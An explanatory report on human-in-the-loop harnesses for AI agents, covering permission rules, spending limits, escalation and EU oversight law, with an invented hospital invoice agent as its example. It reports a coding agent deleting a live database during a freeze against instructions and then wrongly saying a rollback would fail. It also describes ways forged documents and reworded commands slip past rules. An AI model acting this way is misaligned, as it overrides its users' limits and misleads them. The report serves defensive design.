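# Human-in-the-loop scaffolding for AI agents on critical tasks: editable rules, retries and escalation

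## What human-in-the-loop scaffolding is

Human-in-the-loop scaffolding is the software around an AI agent that determines which of the agent's actions run immediately, which are retried after a failure, and which wait for a person. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as programs that open files or send payments. Agents now pay bills, alter databases and run infrastructure, where a mistake can be expensive and hard to undo.

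Some engineers use "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run, such as the instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the program that operates during the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that the two overlap, because the running program keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents, and uses "harness" for the whole layer between the model and its environment. The term "human in the loop" is older and has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where a person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. The aviation and weapons meanings matter most for critical tasks.

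### An agent that pays invoices

This report uses an invented hospital as its example throughout. The hospital's agent matches suppliers' invoices to orders and pays them. It makes 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 400 are payments and the rest open invoices, look up orders and update supplier records. Each human review of an action costs the hospital 5 euros, and a wrong payment costs it 500 euros on average.

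The agent can do harm in at least four ways. It can pay the wrong payee, perhaps because two suppliers have similar names or the model called the right tool with the wrong account number. It can pay the right supplier twice, typically when the bank's confirmation goes missing and the software sends the order again. It can overwrite a supplier's bank record after reading a forged letter that announces a new account. It can also miss a deadline by doing nothing.

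The changed bank record is the worst of these. It is not a payment, so it sits among the 9,600 other calls, and afterward every payment to that supplier will match the false record. Unlike the others, the missed deadline comes from caution. A harness that holds every doubtful invoice over a long weekend will reliably cause late fees.

### The path of one tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness runs a loop that uses this text to carry out tasks. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a loop in which the harness gives the model the current state, searches its output for tool calls, runs the tools, and returns the results. The loop repeats until the task is complete.

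Suppose the agent has matched an invoice for 1,840 euros of surgical gloves to an order. The model's next reply contains a short structured text that names the payment tool, the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. No money has moved yet. Joshi (2026) calls such a reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from building one desktop harness.

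The harness now checks that the request is complete, since a connection can drop halfway through a reply and a poorly designed harness may run the half-written call. Then it checks the request against its rules. Gertler and colleagues describe a permission model that sorts actions into those the harness allows automatically, those that need approval and those it prohibits. If the hospital's rule allows payments under 2,000 euros to suppliers whose bank details have not changed recently, the payment for the gloves goes ahead without approval. The harness logs the payment before sending it, so that a record remains if it crashes. It then calls the bank's software, which is the only step that has an effect in the outside world. When the bank confirms the payment, the harness uses an identifier to match the confirmation to the original request, and the model receives it as text and goes on to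 the next step.

Rules act before an agent's action takes effect, and they must be part of the harness to count as rules. A hospital could instead write "never pay more than 2,000 euros without asking" into the model's instructions. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context the model can see, which it may or may not follow; a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines a guardrail as any programmed limit on the agent and an oversight policy as a specification of where a human must intervene. The 2,000-euro rule is both, since it blocks automatic payment above the limit and requires a clerk to take over at that point.

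A payment gate second-guesses one kind of model output, the decision to make a payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves no room for such checks, because it assigns all reasoning to the model and says the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". That division of labour suits a research assistant, but it cannot be taken literally for an agent with access to a bank account.

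Retries and fallbacks act after something has gone wrong. If the bank's confirmation never arrives, the harness cannot determine whether the payment failed or only the message about it. Repeating a lookup would be harmless, but repeating a payment may pay the supplier twice unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise the repeat and carry it out at most once. A fallback is a different way of proceeding, such as querying the bank's list of completed payments, or stopping and leaving the invoice open. Recording what happened matters as much as choosing how to respond. Joshi describes harnesses that handle an error locally and then store the turn as "completed", so the history looks as if nothing went wrong. At the hospital, this would mean marking an invoice as done when it had not been paid.

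Escalation hands the decision to a person, either because a rule requires it or because the agent asks. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. The checkpoint can come before a payment that is over the limit, or after a failed action that isn't safe to retry. In both cases the harness has to hold the pending action, show it to a reviewer and resume with the answer. If the reviewer refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, and the model may then propose something else.

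All of this is ordinary engineering, but it is easy to get wrong. Joshi turned the catalogue into a 30-item checklist and applied it to the harness the catalogue came from, which Joshi had built. The harness met 11 items, failed 14, and was not tested on 5. This is one builder's assessment of one program, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the industry.

The surrounding layer also changes how a given model behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary OpenAI experiments in which models' measured tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a bare research set-up. The harness and instructions changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to the harness alone. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* predicts that harnesses will get simpler as models absorb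 abilities that once needed outside support. That seems plausible for planning or memory, but less so for approval, because a hospital may still want to approve an excellent agent's actions, as it does an excellent accountant's.

### Where the person stands

A clerk can approve each payment beforehand, watch payments go by with the power to interrupt, or review them afterwards. If the clerk does nothing, a payment that needs prior approval waits, possibly past its deadline, while one the clerk is only watching goes through. For example, the harness might queue each payment for thirty minutes and release it unless the clerk cancels, so the protection depends on the clerk's attention during that time. Under later review, the money has already gone and the clerk can only ask for it back. Later review therefore suits actions the hospital can reverse and is a poor fit for a payment to a fraudster.

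Only prior approval is a human-in-the-loop checkpoint in Luo and Leon-Garcia's sense, because it is the only arrangement in which execution pauses for an answer, though people use the phrase loosely for all three. Whichever arrangement the hospital picks, the harness must detect whether anyone is present. If nobody is there at three in the morning, a thirty-minute veto window only delays the automated action. Joshi calls a turn (the work from the message that starts the agent until the agent returns control) "watched" when a person is present to answer questions and "unwatched" otherwise.

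These arrangements have a well-known ancestor. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, at a time when fully autonomous machines for the job were out of reach. They set out ten levels of automation between a human who does everything and a computer that ignores the human. In the condensed version that most later authors reproduce, the middle of the scale reads like a menu for the hospital:

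| Level | What the computer does | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The agent drafts a payment and a clerk sends it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | A clerk approves each payment |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto | Payments leave the queue unless a clerk cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | A clerk reads a report of every payment |
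| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The records exist, and somebody may look |

The condensed list leaves out parts of the original table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues revisited in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which. Its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", so it described one decision, such as whether to pay an invoice, and not a whole system. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. A computer that only lists the options ranks low, but it has a lot of power if it filters the list and the human has no other way to learn what was left out. An invoice agent that chooses which discrepancies to mention to the clerk is in that position.

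Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the scheme more flexible by separating acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that a designer can automate each to a different degree. The hospital's agent could read and match invoices unsupervised and propose payments, but need a clerk's approval to send them. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it, a point others had made much more forcefully.

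### What is left for the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses automation in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator must also take over when things go wrong, which is when the job is hardest. By then the operator is out of practice, because skills decay without use, and short of information, because knowledge of the system's current state takes time to build up. Bainbridge mentions operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

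People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge reports from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when the designer installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. The operator then has no good standard for checking its decisions and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

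This carries over only partly to a clerk with a queue of invoices. The half-hour limit concerns watching a nearly static display, so it applies most directly to the arrangement where the clerk watches and may interrupt. It applies less to a clerk who approves payments one at a time, because that clerk has a task to do. The clerk's judgment is also sometimes better than the agent's, because language models make errors, such as accepting a forged letter as real, that a person can catch with a phone call. The decay of skill carries over more readily, because someone who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years will be slow to spot a bad match. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony applies to AI agents generally, though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

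Bainbridge's remedies are still useful. Machines should watch for rare events and sound an alarm, and automatic systems "should fail obviously". Where stopping is simple and causes little loss, the system should stop by itself. An aircraft cannot do that in flight, but a system that processes invoices can usually stop until the next morning.

### When to interrupt

Bainbridge explains why a person may be a weak safeguard, but not when a system should call on one. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats that decision as a calculation. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. The paper's test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

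Leave asking aside for a moment. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user does want it, and *L* the loss from acting when the user does not, both measured against doing nothing. Acting has the higher expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which puts the threshold at

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If an unwanted action does nine times as much damage as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.9. It should ask when it is neither confident enough to act nor doubtful enough to drop the matter. Questions can also be a nuisance, so one of Horvitz's twelve principles is that a system should take into account that it is "potentially bothering a user needlessly". Another is to do less, but do it correctly, when uncertainty is high. For example, LookOut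 showed the whole week if it could not identify the day. An invoice agent can similarly prepare a draft and leave someone else to send it.

A mistake by LookOut opened an unwanted calendar window, while a mistake by an agent that pays a hospital's invoices can lose money. LookOut also had a classifier, which Horvitz had trained on about a thousand messages sorted for the purpose, to estimate the probability that a user wanted help. The invoice agent's harness has no such ready-made estimate.

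At the hospital, reviewing all 10,000 tool calls would cost 50,000 euros a day. Reviewing only the payments would cost 2,000 euros, as much as four wrong payments, so it covers its cost only if reviewers catch at least four errors a day, or one in every hundred payments. This would also miss the changed bank record. Reviewing nothing would save the 2,000 euros, but the hospital would learn of its errors from its suppliers. Reviewers' time is limited too, since a single clerk who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Approving so many payments, nearly all of them correct, can lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

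## Deciding which actions need a person

Reviewing every payment would be expensive and would still miss the changed bank record. The hospital can better choose which actions need a person by grading each one on its possible effects.

### Grading the actions

The hospital starts by listing everything the agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this the agent's action-space and says it depends mainly on which tools the agent has and what it is permitted to do with them. The list is short if the agent has a dozen narrow tools, but endless if it has a tool that operates a screen and mouse, because it can then do nearly anything a person at that computer can. Anyone who wants to grade actions should therefore start by giving the agent narrow tools.

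Each action on the list then needs five answers:

- **Can the hospital undo it?** A clerk can delete a draft in a moment, but a payment comes back only if the recipient returns it. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract.
- **How much damage can it do?** The answer should include later actions that rely on this one.
- **Whom does it affect?** The hospital can correct its own records, but it cannot make a supplier forget an email.
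- **How soon would an error show?** The option to undo something is worth little while nobody knows that it went wrong.
- **Did the user authorise it?** If the finance director tells the agent to pay this month's approved invoices, that covers the payments. It does not cover a new bank account that a letter among the invoices asks for. IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves.

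The answers lead to one of four treatments. The agent runs an action freely if it changes nothing and sends nothing out. It runs and logs an action if errors are easy to correct, or if the possible loss is too small to justify a review. (The harness records every call, but "log" here means adding the action to a list that a clerk reads afterwards.) The harness holds an action for approval if an error would be costly and hard to reverse, or if nobody has authorised it yet. It always blocks actions that could never be needed to process an invoice.

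Averaging the five answers would be a mistake, because good answers to some questions can hide bad answers to others. A changed bank record looks safe on two of them, since a clerk can retype the old number in seconds and the change affects only the hospital's own database, but the delay and the damage make it dangerous.

| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Possible damage | Who is affected | When an error shows | Authorised? | Treatment |
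|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None | Nobody | Does not matter | Yes | Run freely |
| Mark an invoice as disputed | Yes | A late fee | Supplier | At the due date | Yes | Run and log |
| Email a supplier's address on file to ask for an order number | No | Slight | Supplier | Within days | Yes | Run and log |
| Pay a matched invoice under 2,000 euros to an account that has not changed recently | Only if the payee agrees | Under 2,000 euros | Hospital, supplier | Within weeks | Yes, by a standing rule | Run and log, up to a cumulative limit |
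| Pay 2,000 euros or more | Only if the payee agrees | Thousands of euros | Hospital, supplier | Within weeks | Not yet | Hold for approval |
| Change a supplier's bank account | The record, but not the payments | Every later payment | Hospital, supplier | When the supplier chases its money | Not yet | Hold for approval |
| Add a new supplier | The record, but not the payments | Payments to a sham company | Hospital | Perhaps never, since a sham company does not complain | Not yet | Hold for approval |
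| Raise the agent's own payment limit | The limit, but not the payments | No ceiling | Hospital | Perhaps at the next audit | No | Never allow |

Where the choice between logging and holding is close, the hospital can calculate it. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *D* the damage if it is, *r* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops) and *c* the cost of a review. A review pays for itself when

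*p* × *r* × *D* > *c*.

Reviewing payments breaks even when 1 in 100 is bad, as given earlier, provided the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 50. Now suppose a false bank record diverts twenty payments of 500 euros each before the supplier complains, for a total of 10,000 euros. With a reviewer who catches every error, reviewing changes to bank records is worth the cost if more than 1 in 2,000 is bad.

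The hospital will not know *p* when it starts. IMDA lists conditions that raise it, including complex tasks, more freedom for the agent to choose its own steps, and contact with outside data. Invoices and letters come from outside, which is a reason to start strict and relax later.

The table also makes the reviewers' job manageable. Suppose 60 of the 400 daily payments are for 2,000 euros or more or go to a recently changed account, and the agent proposes 15 new suppliers or bank changes a day. Reviewers then see 75 requests a day, at a cost of 375 euros. Instead of 72 seconds per request, a single clerk has more than six minutes, which is enough time to phone a supplier.

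Dayos, a company that automates office software, graded its internal IT requests in much the same way, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos reasons that errors in the automated group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is less convincing for access requests, which are in the same group, because someone who gets access by mistake can copy files before the next audit.

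### Why a tool's name is too coarse

The table grades payments above and below 2,000 euros differently, although the agent makes both with the same tool. Simple gates often ignore such differences. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, includes sample code that holds every call to "create_issue", a tool that posts a report on the code-hosting site GitHub. The gate treats a note in a private test project like a post on a public one. The sample rule doesn't use the call's arguments (details such as target and amount), although they are available at the gate and the same guide recommends showing all of them to reviewers.

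At the hospital, the same tool may correct a misspelt street and replace a bank account. A gate that checks only the tool's name must hold both changes for approval or let both through. If it holds both, clerks will spend the day approving spelling corrections and could easily miss the forged bank account among them.

Approvals that outlast a single call have the same weakness. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which lets a developer approve a type of command once for a whole project. The developer might approve a command that downloads documentation from a certain web address, and a later command can begin with the same words but then write an unexpected file to the disk after the download. CodeBuddy checks for such suspicious commands and can require fresh approval. A stricter design would tie the approval to the exact command, so that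 any addition would need new approval. This would interrupt the developer more often, but it would not depend on software to detect suspicious commands.

A useful grade therefore covers the tool together with its target, amount and destination, and the hospital has to write that combination into its rules. No list will include every combination. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it.

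### Small actions that add up

Even a precise grade covers only one action at a time. Under the hospital's rule, an agent could make 340 payments of 1,999 euros, nearly 680,000 euros in total, without approval, and the rule doesn't limit the number of payments. An agent might also pay a 6,000-euro invoice in four instalments of 1,500 euros, either because a dishonest supplier asked for it or because it found that smaller payments go through faster.

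A cumulative limit closes this gap by counting what has already happened. Let *L* be the limit for some period, *S* the total of all payments already sent or pending in that period, and *a* the proposed payment. The harness releases the payment without approval only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and otherwise holds it for a reviewer. With a limit of 5,000 euros per supplier over seven days, the first three instalments go through and the fourth waits. The hospital has still paid 4,500 euros that nobody approved. The limit caps the loss but does not prevent it, so the hospital should set it at a sum it can afford to lose.

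A spending limit is safer over a rolling period than with a reset at midnight, because a reset lets an agent spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. If two copies of the agent run at once, each may see the same 1,500 euros remaining and spend it, so the harness has to keep one shared total and reserve the amount before it sends the payment. If a payment's outcome is unclear, the harness should count it as sent until someone finds out what happened.

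A limit per supplier does not stop an agent from paying small amounts to a hundred sham suppliers, so the hospital also needs a limit on total payments. IMDA describes such a limit at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to total base salaries plus a margin. This method suits payroll because the total hardly changes from month to month. A hospital's invoices vary more, so its limit needs a wider margin. A limit on the total also cannot detect whether the agent has swapped two salaries, which is one reason to check account details separately, as Terminal 3's agent does.

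Limits can count things other than money, such as supplier records changed in a day or records opened in an hour. Reading one record is harmless, but reading all of them may be the start of a data leak.

Some harmful combinations of actions can't be prevented by capping a total. For example, a forged letter might give a new telephone number for a supplier, and a second letter a week later might give a new bank account. A clerk who calls the new number to check the account would reach the fraudster. The hospital should grade changes to a telephone number as strictly as changes to the account it helps to verify, or have clerks call a number that was on file well before the request.

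### What published guidance recommends

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible ones need explicit approval. AWS has no tier for forbidden actions, but it recommends automatically filtering out policy violations before a reviewer sees them, which has much the same effect.

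IMDA lists kinds of action that may need approval instead of setting fixed tiers. These are actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, unusual for the agent, or singled out by the user, such as purchases above a chosen amount. Unusual actions are a helpful addition to the hospital's table. For example, a payment of 1,800 euros to a supplier that normally bills 90 is under the limit but should still be reviewed.

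This guidance is hardest to follow exactly for small payments, which are irreversible but low-risk. AWS's "high-risk or irreversible" criterion would send all of them to a reviewer. IMDA also gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, and Cloudflare includes payments, emails and data changes among the actions worth confirming. A hospital that took any of these literally would be back to reviewing 400 payments a day. However, IMDA also describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. That seems better for routine invoices, provided there is also a cumulative limit.

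AWS and IMDA warn of mostly different mistakes. AWS focuses on problems in the workflow. The same oversight for every action slows routine work or lets a serious action through, vague criteria send the wrong actions to review, and approvals without a time limit leave the agent stalled when no reviewer is available. IMDA pays more attention to approval fatigue and to limits that exist only in the model's instructions. It suggests watching for a low rejection rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, though a very good agent would also produce one.

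None of this guidance measures how many errors a grading scheme prevents. AWS and Cloudflare recommend products they sell, and IMDA's cases describe what companies chose to do. Dayos, for instance, saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case gives no error rate for any of its tiers. The guidance suggests good questions to ask about an action, but it is weaker evidence for any particular threshold.

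### Where the law requires a person

Singapore's framework is voluntary. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance to organisations. The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, and its Article 14 covers human oversight.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output,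 and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a clerk with no power to refuse a payment would not qualify.

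These duties cover only high-risk systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others fall within the areas in Annex III of the Act. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Paying suppliers is not among them, so the hospital's invoice agent is probably outside Article 14, even if it pays out large sums.

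Other software in the same building may be high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that evaluates whether a person is eligible for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. The Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which aim to settle such borderline cases, were open for consultation until 23 July 2026.

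Annex III's finance entries include systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. A bank's AI agent that scores loan applicants would therefore need a person who can overrule the score, but Article 14 would not require that person to confirm every score.

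As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. They will apply to systems in the Annex III areas from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. For systems in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

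## Writing and enforcing rules that users can edit

The treatments in the hospital's table take effect only once someone writes them in a form the harness can apply. A programmer may write these rules at first, but clerks and the finance director will want to change them whenever a supplier or a threshold changes. Rules commonly take one of four forms, which differ in who can write them, what they can express and how they fail.

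| Form | Who can write it | What it can express | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent's model | Anyone | Anything the model can understand | The model misreads it, loses it or acts against it |
| List of allowed, ask-first and denied actions | A user with a little training | Tool names and simple patterns in their arguments | A harmful action in an unexpected form matches nothing |
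| Formal policy language | A programmer, or a language model whose work someone checks | Exact conditions on amounts, accounts or earlier actions | A condition is wrong or missing |
| Plain-language policy for a separate classifier | Anyone who can describe the workplace | Matters of judgment, such as whether a request covers an action | The classifier judges wrongly |

### Why an instruction is not enough

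In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that it did this despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

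The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. When asked to explain itself, the agent apologised and mentioned panic, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

Replit's software setup explains more. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was then using one database for preview, testing and production. The agent therefore had working access to live data, and apparently only an instruction protected that data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with structural changes: separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. Replit documents that the editor now keeps using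 the development database after an app goes live. An agent that ignores a freeze can still ruin the development copy, but its changes no longer go directly to customers' data.

The freeze was only an instruction, which a model may not follow. The harness applies a rule after the model has written its tool call, so the rule holds even if the model doesn't follow instructions. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions influence what the model tries to do, but "they don't change what Claude Code allows".

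Instructions can also be lost when a conversation gets too long for the model. The harness may replace older messages with a summary, which may leave out a sentence such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it". Anthropic warns Claude Code's users about this and recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

Recent results are not good enough to rely on models to follow instructions, though better models might do so more reliably. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one fact about authority, so the model should act in one and refuse in the other. For example, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone, and its author is either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. When the harness labelled each document with its author and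 listed what the user was permitted to do, the models got both cases right in 49% of pairs. Without that information the two cases looked the same, and the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs.

Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. Their conclusion that authorisation checks belong in the harness would still hold for payments unless models improved greatly. They also audited four related open-source harnesses and found that none compared a tool call with the user's permissions.

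The hospital should still give its rules to the model. An agent given the 2,000-euro limit can warn a clerk early that a payment will need approval, and it will waste less time on payments that the harness would refuse.

### How a set of rules reaches a decision

Suppose the hospital writes these six rules, where "ask" means that the harness holds the action for a clerk:

| Rule | Effect | Applies to |
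|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Any change to the agent's own limits or rules |
| 2 | Ask | Adding a supplier, or changing a supplier's bank account or telephone number |
| 3 | Ask | A payment of 2,000 euros or more |
| 4 | Ask | A payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days, or one that would take the supplier's seven-day total above 5,000 euros |
| 5 | Allow | A payment that matches an approved order |
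| 6 | Allow | Looking up records, marking an invoice as disputed, or emailing a supplier at the address on file |

To get a definite result from a set like this, the hospital also has to decide how the harness matches a call to a rule, what happens when no rule matches, which rule wins a conflict, and whose actions the rules cover. Here the rules cover every copy of the invoice agent, whoever started it. Deny rules override ask rules, which override allow rules, and the harness refuses any call that no rule matches.

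To match a call against a rule, the harness has to look up the date the account last changed and the supplier's total for the week in the hospital's records, because the agent's request doesn't include them. The harness should also do its own comparison of the invoice and the order, because an agent that has misread an invoice will mistakenly report a match.

The first payment is the 1,840 euros for surgical gloves. The order exists, the account is two years old and the hospital has paid this supplier nothing else this week. Only rule 5 matches, so the payment goes out.

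The next payment is 1,200 euros for bandages. It matches an approved order, so rule 5 allows it, but the supplier's account changed nine days ago, so rule 4 requires a clerk. Ask rules override allow rules, so the harness holds the payment while a clerk phones the supplier on a number that predates the change.

The last invoice is for 640 euros, from a plumber who came at night to fix a burst pipe. Nobody had time to raise an order, so neither rule 5 nor any other rule matches. The harness refuses the payment and returns the reason to the agent. Rule 6 then lets the agent email the plumber to ask for an order number, but that won't help much because there isn't one. If such invoices are common, the hospital should make "ask" the default for payments or add a seventh rule.

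In the bandages example, the outcome depends on the order in which the rules are checked. Claude Code checks its rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. Docker's agent tool has the same three lists but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. There, rule 5 would match before the harness got to rule 4, and the money would go to the new account without review. A hospital that moved its six rules unchanged from Claude Code to Docker's tool could therefore lose a safeguard. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule wherever a person should confirm.

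Precedence also affects how people edit rules. Suppose the clerks no longer want to approve a 9,000-euro electricity bill every month, so they add a rule that allows payments to the utility. Under Claude Code's order, the new rule has no effect because rule 3 still matches. Someone has to edit rule 3 itself to exempt the utility. The clerks may find this annoying, but it prevents a carelessly added rule from cancelling an existing restriction.

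The default for actions that match no rule matters as much as the rules themselves, and it may depend on a setting. When a shell command matches no rule, Claude Code generally prompts the user in manual mode, refuses the command in the mode for unattended runs with pre-approved tools, and sends it to a classifier for review in auto mode. Testing rules in one mode and then running the agent in another therefore means testing a different policy from the one in use.

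Lists work best when there is only one way to write an action, which isn't true of shell commands. A Claude Code rule that denies commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A payment tool with separate fields for account and amount mostly avoids this problem. However, Claude Code's lists can compare a field only with an exact value or a text pattern, so they cannot express "2,000 euros or more". Rule 3 would need a small program that inspects each call before it runs, or a more expressive language.

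### Formal policy languages

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. The first half of rule 4 might look like this:

```
rule @recent_account
trigger
  pay_supplier
check
  account_changed_within(30)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

A clerk could read this rule and change 30 to 60. But a programmer has to write the function that checks the condition, so the clerk can't add a new kind of check. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model reconsider.

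AgentSpec has no allow rules, and an action that triggers no rule goes ahead. The plumber would get paid at once unless the hospital added a rule for payments without an order. If several rules match, all of them take effect, but Wang and colleagues do not specify which comes first when rules conflict, such as when one stops the agent and another runs a substitute action.

They tested the language on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran code. It received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the rules intercepted more than 90% of the unsafe programs. The second directed a robot through household tasks. Without rules, it carried out hazardous instructions, including 79% of those that would break or drop something. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The third was a self-driving system that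 had broken the law. With rules, it complied in all eight traffic scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took about one to three milliseconds in the code and robot tests.

These figures are impressive, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The experiment shows that the language can express such rules and that the harness applies them. It gives little evidence of how well a hospital's rules would catch a fraud that nobody had thought of.

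A second experiment is closer to that question. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the code and robot cases and none of the driving ones. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. The robot result is hard to interpret because the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of hazards stopped and as precision (the share of alarms that were justified). One rule was too narrow and protected only the system files that had appeared in the examples. Another was too broad and prohibited pouring liquids altogether, which kept the robot from watering a plant. If a model wrote the hospital's rules, they could similarly block last year's fraud but miss a slight variation, or hold every payment.

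*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and has the harness block every call that no rule allows. When the agent proposes a call, the harness checks the tool's rules, starting with those that forbid calls and then moving to those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If the call is blocked, a fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return a message so that the model can try something else. Rule 3 would forbid payments of 2,000 euros or more, with "ask the user" as the fallback. Progent's conditions can compare numbers, but they use only the call's arguments. Those don't include the supplier's seven-day total, so the hospital would need a separate check for it.

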